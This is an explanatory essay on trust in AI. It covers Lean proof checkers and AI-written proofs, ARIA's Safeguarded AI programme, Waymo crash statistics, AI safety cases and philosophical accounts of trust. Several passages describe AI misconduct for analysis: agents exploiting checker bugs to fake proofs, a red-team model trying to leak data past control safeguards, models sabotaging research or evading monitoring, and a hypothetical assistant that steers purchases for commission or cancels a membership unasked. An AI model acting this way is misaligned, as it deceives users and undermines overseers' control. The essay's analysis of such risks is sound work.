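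The proof language Lean has a small program, called the kernel, that decides whether a proof is valid. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean's developers recommend running several other checkers as well, in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to use one to fake a proof without being asked.

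*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. A formal proof shows that one of them, con-leche, can't accept a false proof if standard set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's supervision. This breaks the letter of the rule that AI should not write the checker, though it arguably keeps to the spirit, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. But someone who doubts the official kernel can't remove that doubt with a proof it checked. They have to rely instead on agreement among several separately written checkers.

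### AI-written proofs in 2026

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that AI was not yet good enough at proving things about software to carry out their plan. They hoped it soon would be, and that has largely happened. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Claude helped find the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean.

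Nobody could have read the whole proof overnight, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. People had to judge only whether the statement at the end was the real Riemann hypothesis. That statement is a couple of lines in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the proof, working from an exported copy that malicious code in the original files could not affect.

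The logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) show that the checking was quick. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check it on a large computer, and con-leche took just over three. Sutherland used an AI coding tool to run the checks but published the files and instructions so that anyone with a big enough machine could repeat them.

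Dozens of Claude agents wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to the same post, AI-generated Lean code needs several tests before anyone accepts it, and nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

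Most people will never run a proof checker themselves. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) accepts Lean-checked results but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority. Even so, a Lean user has to trust only the statement and the checkers, and several groups with no stake in the result can examine both.

AI can also prove things about working software. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression program, in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte with the new version and then decompressing it returns the original data (theorem reproduced in de Moura 2026, in *Lean*). No set of tests could cover every such file. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy it. The rewritten program also passed zlib's test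 suite, which is evidence that it does more than return its input unchanged.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that also writes the specifications. With almost no human involvement, it produced over 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

Producing proofs is therefore no longer the main obstacle for mathematics and much ordinary software. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because mathematicians had agreed for over a century on exactly what needed proving. Nobody has stated as precisely what it would mean for a powerful AI system to be harmless. Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so they will need to audit these most carefully. Large neural networks also remain hard to verify even when the specification is clear.

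### Proving one layer at a time

Proving that an entire driverless car is safe would require a specification and a world model for everything the car does. A narrower approach is to use proofs to verify individual layers of its software, starting with those whose jobs are easiest to define. The lowest layer is the operating system's kernel, which controls which programs can use which parts of memory and which devices. It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker. Engineers can prove that the operating system's kernel keeps programs apart, so that a hacker who breaks into the entertainment system can't use it to change the commands sent to the brakes.

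Engineers have already formally verified a small kernel called seL4, though Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. In HACMS, a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real vehicles. According to Ammann, one of the vehicles was a helicopter with people on board. The work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, but AI could reduce it.

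At a higher layer, a small verified program could act as a gate between an AI driver and the controls. Before passing on a command to speed up, the gate would check whether the car could still stop within the clear road ahead. Suppose the AI driver requests 20 metres per second with 35 metres of clear road. With the same reaction time and brakes as in the earlier calculation, the car would need about 43 metres to stop, so the gate would block the command. Engineers would not need to understand the AI driver to prove that the gate always applies this rule. Their proof would not establish that the 35 metres of road are clear, because that figure comes from the car's sensors and the software that interprets their data.

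Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a requirement can be easier to write for a whole self-driving car than for its parts. Nobody can formally define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but an engineer can specify that the car must not hit one. In their example, the specification is a "rulebook" in which some rules take priority over others. The world model covers the other road users, the weather and the rest of the car. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core safety rules, which depend on weaker assumptions about the road.

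### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. David Dalrymple, who led the paper on guaranteed safe AI, set it up in 2024. Ammann recounts that it was meant to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies the AI's proposed actions before allowing them.

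The programme changed direction in November 2025, when Dalrymple cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for it. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the competition's £18 million into tools for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had also hoped that the riskiest AI might not become openly available, but its *Safeguarded AI* describes that hypothesis as falsified.

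Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a deadline of October 31, 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The programme's theory projects are still working on more ambitious guarantees. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of these as closed, but others are still active, including one at Oxford on formally certifying AI agents.

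ARIA originally tried to make proof a condition for using powerful AI, but it now uses powerful AI to prove that other software is secure. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, so the change does not show that the original aim was technically impossible. Verified software would protect people from some attacks by an AI system, but it would not show that the AI itself is safe. Ammann hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme is due to end in late 2027.

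## The view that testing and a track record are enough

People already rely on many machines and medicines that nobody has proved safe. Engineers calculate the stresses in an aircraft wing, but they also test real wings. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke, at 154% of the greatest load it expected them to meet in service. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. Lift passengers depend on brakes that inspectors test from time to time, and on a long record in which lifts have very rarely fallen.

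Supporters of this view would treat AI in the same way. Developers would test a system, release it gradually, record what goes wrong and fix it. A proof covers only what is in its world model, and engineers may not think to include a mattress in the road or a police officer waving cars through a red light. A test on a real street includes such things if they happen to be there.

Tests miss things too, so the approach depends on people investigating failures. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal gave way. The manufacturer's own tests had missed this weakness, and designers of later airliners allowed for it.

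Investigators can also act before anyone is hurt. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company said it had fully installed a software fix by November 17, 2025. A year later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal road-safety agency began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo had reported no collisions. People who hold this view want regulators to follow up in this way, though a year is a long time for such a fault to last.

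### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails independently with probability *p* on each trial. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set this chance to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

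If 300 patients take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the drug could still harm as many as one patient in 100. At any higher rate, a trial of 300 patients would show no serious reactions less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below one in 100 also depends on what was known about the drug beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

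A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, if it were close to the human one, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Injuries are much more common, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars at least match the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before selling their cars, developers could not show by test-driving alone that the cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

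Their calculation treats the miles as the only evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons for confidence in it. The author considers it more useful to ask how much the miles add to those reasons, but agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Waymo combines miles driven by many versions of its software, because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its record is therefore better evidence of how well the company has built and checked its software over the years than of how safe a new update is. Where one failure could be catastrophic, the tolerable failure rate may be too low for any practical number of trials to confirm.

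### Waymo's record

Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's report, one company has driven almost the distance they calculated. Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its crash rates per million miles were far below its estimates for human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
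|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |

The first row is based on very few crashes. It implies that Waymo's cars had about three, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Luck could have kept Waymo's number down, but with three crashes, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is just under nine, or about 0.03 per million miles, which is still a small fraction of the human rate.

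The crash rate of comparable human drivers is harder to establish than the number of Waymo's crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the roads and driving conditions also match. To estimate the human rate, Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too little to compare.

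The human benchmark for serious crashes varies greatly by location. It is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco but 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages.

People don't report roughly a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to account for them. It doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are.

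The benchmark also counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle for every 100 miles. A Waymo usually collides with somebody else's car, so counting vehicles gives the fair comparison.

Waymo omits crashes in which nothing touched its car from its comparison with human drivers, because police records generally omit vehicles that nothing touched. This exclusion could hide real harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a case from October 2025, when a Waymo that was not meant to use freeways drove onto one and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes this crash both because it happened on a freeway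 and because the Waymo was not hit. The same rule applies to human drivers, but if driverless cars stop in odd places more often than people do, the comparison will miss some of the danger.

The pattern of crashes supports the idea that the cars drive better. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. The drop was smaller in front-to-rear crashes, where the driver behind is usually the one who could have braked. Waymo's cars had 88 of those, compared with 169 expected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to the federal agency, which requires no mileage figures. Its results are consistent with the especially large drop at intersections.

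### Outside researchers and critics

Waymo's staff did most of this analysis, and Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation. The most thorough independent evaluation so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

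The second figure almost matches Waymo's own 82%, although the two studies used very different benchmarks. Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's estimate of 3.77, partly because they did not add unreported crashes. They also left out Waymo's most trivial crashes, which lowered its rate from 0.67 to 0.28. Comparing the 0.67 with the 1.49 would be unfair to Waymo, but its rate would still be 55% lower than that of human drivers.

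About half of the Waymos in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes with injuries. Another possible explanation is that Waymo's cars are newer than most. But in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims even when compared with recent models.

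Understanding AI examined who caused 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag deployed. In 48 of these, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, another road user ran into it in some other way. Where the Waymo may have been at fault, it was usually too cautious, for example by stopping where it should not have. These findings depend on Waymo's descriptions of its own crashes, but they fit the statistics.

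Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026) argued that nobody yet knows the answer. This is true of driverless cars in general. In 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, and General Motors later closed the company. Waymo is the only American operator that publishes detailed mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the others. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) likewise reports that the industry has no common standard for comparison.

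The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that cities have to decide about Waymo in particular, and that Waymo's injury and airbag data are ample. The writer, whose wife works for Waymo's sister company Google, is right about crashes on surface streets in the cities where Waymo has driven most, but the data are weaker evidence about new cities, snow or freeways.

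Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects it to be years before anyone knows the overall effect of robotaxis at scale. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) he warns that federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

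Some critics would rather compare Waymo with professional drivers, which might be a reasonable standard for a taxi service. One group, Impact NYC, claims that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller (2026), who writes a newsletter about transport, rejects the claim. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that the result would depend heavily on which ones an analyst counted.

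### Deaths

News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of cars stopped at a light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. A second vehicle then struck and killed the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in tempe arizona* (2025). In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

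The total may be higher, because Waymo does not publish a separate count of deaths. Wong (2026) reports in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* that a November 2026 crash in Phoenix involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries.

Only the first two deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison with human drivers, who had 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles in the areas studied between 2021 and 2024. At that rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer, which is just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. About 15 million more miles without a fatal crash would have brought the result within that threshold, while a third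 fatal crash would have raised the 6% to 15%. The human rate also leaves out Atlanta and is not weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives.

The record on deaths is encouraging but much weaker than the record on injuries. The Argument says it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from cars that cause far fewer injuries, which is probably right. But the 95% figure may not apply to deaths. Waymo includes deaths in the category behind that figure regardless of who was to blame, so the two fatal crashes should make up most of the roughly three crashes in it.

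The way people count deaths matters when there are so few. The Argument accuses Bloomberg of comparing human deaths per mile with the number of fatal crashes involving Waymos. This makes Waymo look worse, because one fatal crash can involve several vehicles. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved. The San Francisco crash involved seven vehicles and the Tempe crash three, so Waymo's share is 1/7 plus 1/3, or just under half a death. Human drivers would have caused about 3.4 deaths over the same distance at the American average of 1.26 per 100 million miles.

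Others would count only the deaths the driverless car caused, which may be none. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's human rate. But that human rate includes every death on the road, so a fair comparison would also have to sort human crashes by blame. Koopman's *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* sets out the arguments on both sides. Supporters of counting blame point out that a robotaxi's sensors usually show who was at fault, while opponents prefer deaths per mile because people are used to that measure.

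### How a safety case uses the evidence

A track record comes too late for the first passengers, because someone has to decide that a self-driving car is ready before it has driven enough miles to show that it is. Waymo uses its safety case to make this decision.

Many safety cases separate claims, arguments and evidence. If the claim is that a car will stop for pedestrians at night, the evidence might be the results of 5,000 night-time tests. The argument explains why those results support the claim, for instance because the testers chose streets and clothing like those the car will meet. Writing the argument down lets critics challenge it directly, for example by accepting that the car passed every test but objecting that all the test pedestrians were adults.

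The same structure can apply to a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Redwood Research, describes a hypothetical company that wants to use a model as an agent on its own computers. The main claim is that the model could not leak sensitive data even if it tried. To gather evidence, a "red team" of testers builds a version of the model that tries to leak data and runs it in a copy of the company's systems.

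Suppose this version makes 1,000 attempts and the safeguards stop all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, the safeguards would miss at most about 0.3% of attempts like these. Korbak and colleagues say that to apply this result to the real model, the company must show that the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. If the real model is better at leaking data than the red team's version, the safeguards could miss more than 0.3% of its attempts.

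A safety case of this kind does not require the model to be well-meaning, but another sketch from the institute outlines how to argue that a model is honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI system that does research for a company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The company would train it through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The safety case would then have to show that a system skilled at these debates is also honest, and that it stays honest while in use. Nobody can yet fully support those claims, and part of the sketch lists the research needed to do so.

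Laboratories have used simpler arguments for real models. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested whether its models could reason about how people were monitoring them and evade that monitoring. It found no worrying level of ability, which would support a claim that those models could not secretly work against their developers. Arguments like this stop holding as models improve, and they are weaker if a model can recognise a test and hold back.

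The same year, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. It judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with that overall judgement but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning behind it.

Outside review of this kind may soon become more common. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. The agreement is voluntary, and the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. An auditor with enough access could check that a company ran the tests it describes and did not leave out bad results. Outsiders can already do some of this for Waymo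 because its crash reports are public, but laboratories usually do not publish their internal tests.

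## The view that distrust of a safe system can be reasonable

A customer might accept every test result an AI company reports, all confirmed by an outside auditor, and still not trust the product. The customer could believe that the product serves the company at their expense, or that nobody would be accountable to them if it did. They could believe either without doubting that the product's rate of injuries or data leaks is as low as the auditor found. Whether someone can reasonably keep doubting the safety itself is a separate question.

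Most of the arguments for this kind of distrust come from philosophers writing about people, and some apply to machines better than others.

### Trusting a machine and trusting its makers

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), ties trust to goodwill. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, she writes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting only on his habits. Someone who trusts a friend counts on the friend's goodwill, which is why a friend can betray them. A passenger who gets into a driverless car because of its crash record relies on the car in the way Kant's neighbours relied on him.

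Katherine Hawley defines trust in terms of commitment rather than goodwill. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *How To Be Trustworthy*, she holds that a person trusts someone to do something when they believe that person has committed to it and rely on them to do it. They distrust someone when they believe that person has made a commitment but don't rely on them to keep it.

In 2020 Mark Ryan concluded that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He argued that AI has no feelings towards its users and that nobody can hold it responsible for what it does, so it fails any account of trust that requires either. AI does satisfy accounts that require only a rational expectation of good performance, but Ryan considers that reliance rather than trust. He also warned that calling AI trustworthy draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who build and use it.

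Pritchard reaches a similar conclusion about chatbots from a weaker condition, that a trustworthy informant must believe what they say. He borrows the case of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but they would feel betrayed if they found out she believed none of it. Pritchard thinks a chatbot cannot even be insincere in this way, because it does not understand its own sentences and so cannot believe or disbelieve them. Some researchers dispute that chatbots lack understanding, and the claim is harder to defend now that AI models help to prove conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for over a century. But a model could understand mathematics perfectly and have no goodwill towards the person it is helping, so it might still fail Baier's condition.

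These arguments don't yet show that anyone should distrust a safe machine. If only things with goodwill or commitments can deserve trust in this sense, then only they can deserve distrust, and it makes no more sense to be suspicious of a driverless car than of a thermometer.

The usual answer is that the trust or distrust concerns the people and institutions behind the machine. The philosopher Karen Jones, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes, holds that people can only rely on machinery but can trust firms and government bodies, which have wills in a broad sense. She also leaves room for artificial agents. A passenger could therefore be sure that a driverless taxi won't crash but distrust the company that owns it, perhaps because they expect the company to break a promise to delete the footage from inside the car. This is distrust by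 Hawley's definition because the company has made a commitment and the passenger doesn't rely on the company to keep it.

Hawley herself recommended giving up the idea of trusting a group. Even if she was right, the passenger can still distrust the executives who made the promise. Either way, evidence about the car's driving doesn't settle a doubt about its owner. Settling that doubt would take something like a history of kept promises or a contract that a court would enforce.

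### Surveys of trust in AI companies

Polls about "AI" alone can't separate distrust of the technology from distrust of its makers, but several recent polls covered both. In May 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 American adults, and 63% said they trusted AI only a little or not at all (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Given a list of statements about American AI companies, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 28% agreed that the people who run the companies are not trustworthy. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither statement. On this evidence, lack of trust in the leaders is much more common than distrust of them.

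Pollsters find more hostility when they ask for a direct verdict. CNBC asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%, while 81% said they did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). In November 2026, 33% of American adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for any other group in the survey (Ludwig, 2026, *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*). That question covered the leaders of all technology companies, including companies that have little to do with AI.

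The wording of a question can change which institution people trust least. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans from late 2025, in which only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Laughlin's respondents, who were asked whom they trusted to *use* AI responsibly, trusted the federal government less than AI companies. People may think that a company can run its own product competently but should not set the rules.

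Some polling also suggests that trust in AI and trust in its makers change separately. In both August 2024 and February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to the Pew Research Center. Laughlin found that the share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% to 36% between August 2025 and May 2026. This comparison is only suggestive because the dates and pollsters differ.

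None of these figures shows why people feel as they do. A respondent who distrusts AI executives may expect them to spy on users or to cut corners on safety, and only the first would be distrust of a safe system. A third of Laughlin's respondents agreed that AI companies collect and misuse personal data, and 31% agreed that they put profit before the public good. Better accuracy would not remove either concern, but respondents who agree with these criticisms may have other reasons for their distrust.

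Anthropic's survey comes closer to separating competence from other concerns, because it asked people both how well AI performs various tasks and whether they want it in their own jobs. Three quarters said that AI is at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involved in such work, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions. These people may enjoy the work or want to keep their jobs, rather than distrust AI, and 64% of respondents worried that AI would cause job losses. People were also more willing to use AI for tasks at which they thought it more capable, as the view that trust should match reliability would predict.

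Comparisons between countries suggest that trust depends on more than the product. Laughlin subtracts the share of people who distrust ChatGPT from the share who trust it, and gets 80 in Nigeria, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. ChatGPT is much the same everywhere, so differences in its reliability are unlikely to explain the 77-point gap between Nigeria and Canada. The gap might come from differences in news coverage, in the alternatives people have, or in how they answer surveys.

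Open-ended questions could reveal more about why people distrust AI. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask over 1,100 Americans what they would tell the leaders of the biggest AI companies, but the participants had all opted in, and people who strongly distrust AI are probably the least likely to agree to be interviewed by one. An experiment would be better. Every participant would read about the same car with the same verified crash record, but researchers would vary who owns it. If participants trusted the car less when its owner had a bad reputation for privacy, that would be direct evidence of distrust that does not depend on safety.

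### Harms that the specification leaves out

A claim of safety covers only the harms it lists. Suppose an AI assistant shops for household goods for its user. Its maker shows that it almost never buys from a fraudulent seller, leaks card details or orders anything dangerous, and calls it safe on that basis. But some sellers pay the maker a commission of £3 per sale, and the assistant favours their products over equally good ones that cost £4 less. If it does this on 25 of the user's 100 purchases in a year, the user loses £100 and the maker gains £75.

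The assistant can do this without saying anything false. Pritchard describes a car salesman who realises that a customer is badly mistaken about a car's condition and doesn't correct them. Everything the salesman says may be true, but a customer who trusted him would feel betrayed. Similarly, the assistant could describe a kettle accurately and not mention the cheaper one, so it would pass a test that checked only whether its statements were true.

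The user may still be right to use the assistant. If its other purchases save them £250 a year compared with shopping for themselves, they are £150 better off even after the cost of the steering. They have good reason to rely on it for shopping in general and to distrust its choices between similar products. Baier's example of a shopkeeper is very similar. Customers can rely on his concern for his profits to make him guard against poisoned food. They may also trust him to want them unharmed, but perhaps only as long as this doesn't reduce his profits. In the kettle example, goodwill towards the user would reduce the profits of the assistant's maker by £3.

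Someone who thinks trust should depend on safety can reply that the specification was badly written. Steering users toward products that earn a commission harms them, and it can be measured. An auditor could give the assistant 1,000 pairs of equally good products at equal prices and attach a commission to one product in each pair at random. An assistant that ignored commissions would choose the commissioned product about 500 times, and more than 550 times in fewer than one audit in a thousand. If the specification forbade steering, an assistant that failed the audit would count as unsafe, and distrust of it would need no special defence.

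This reply works for any harm that someone has thought of and is willing to write down. But the maker often writes the specification and has a financial reason to leave this harm out. If a regulator added it, the maker could find other ways to profit, such as having the assistant replace things sooner than necessary. A specification that covered everything a user cares about would solve the problem, but it would be at the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, and nobody knows how to write one. If "safe" meant meeting that specification, a safe system would deserve trust almost by definition, but nobody could show that any system was safe.

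A system can also fail its user by trying to help in ways they didn't ask for. Baier imagines a babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better. Even if he meant well, he acted in an untrustworthy way, because nobody had entrusted him with the decoration. If a user asked an assistant only to buy groceries and it also cancelled their unused gym membership, it would save them money, but they would have reason to wonder what it might do next.

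Other systems are not designed to serve the people they affect. Suppose a bank earns £100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses £900 on each one that they don't. It should lend only to people who are more than 90% likely to repay. If 100 applicants each have an 85% chance, an accurate model will reject them all, although about 85 of them would have repaid. Lending to all 100 would cost the bank £5,000 on average, so by the bank's standard the model has worked perfectly.

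Knowles, D'Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Humble Machines*, suggest that the public's distrust of AI comes largely from cases like this. In their account, people see AI systems as distrustful of them and fear being unfairly labeled untrustworthy. They present no survey evidence for this hypothesis. The fear also seems to apply to more than AI. A human loan officer with the same information and costs ought to turn down the same 100 people, so those people's complaint is mainly about the bank's policy. They would have a complaint about the model itself if it treated some trivial detail as a sign that they were a bad risk, which Knowles and colleagues consider more likely when a system is set to be very distrustful.

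### Power without accountability

A system might serve people well and still leave them at somebody's mercy. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, even if it never does. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but the slave can live as they like only because the master allows it.

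Suppose a city council uses an AI system to rank applicants for public housing. Auditors find that it applies the rules correctly and treats applicants no worse than the officials it replaced did. But applicants can't find out why they were ranked as they were, can't appeal, and have no other housing office to go to. The council can also change the ranking whenever it likes. By Pettit's standard, the council dominates the applicants, however well the system works.

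To test whether this is a reason to distrust the system, we can imagine a neighbouring city that runs the same software and gets the same rankings. There, applicants can read the reasons for each decision and take it to an independent panel, and the council needs public approval to change the rules. Applicants in the second city are much less dominated. More accurate software in the first city would not make its applicants any less dominated. So the objection is to the arrangement, not the system. Pettit's theory supports this reading, because he thinks only an agent, such as a person or a company, can dominate anyone.

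The objection may not involve distrust of the council either. An applicant could be certain that the council will never abuse its power and still object to its having so much. Hawley describes an honourable opponent who campaigns openly to have her imprisoned for crimes he only imagines she committed. She can't rely on him for help and may know that he wishes her ill, but she needn't distrust him, because his methods are honest. People can have good reasons to resist a person or an AI system they don't distrust.

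But unaccountable power can give people a reason for distrust, because it affects how its holder is likely to behave. Suppose the maker of the shopping assistant also charges £120 a year, and steering would raise its earnings from £120 to £195 for each user who stays. Steering is then more profitable as long as it drives away fewer than about 38% of users. Where users can easily switch to a competitor, that many might leave. Where switching means losing years of records and preferences, hardly anyone will leave, so users should expect to be steered even if the assistant has never done it before.

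Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, make the related argument that AI companies market chatbots as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for their failures. Makers of ordinary software use disclaimers too, so a disclaimer is weak evidence of bad intentions, but it does remove one reason to expect the company to be careful. Many Americans seem to want that reason restored, and a company could not restore it by publishing better test results. When Anthropic's survey asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, the most popular answer was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm, which 47% put in their top three.

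### The value and the cost of vigilance

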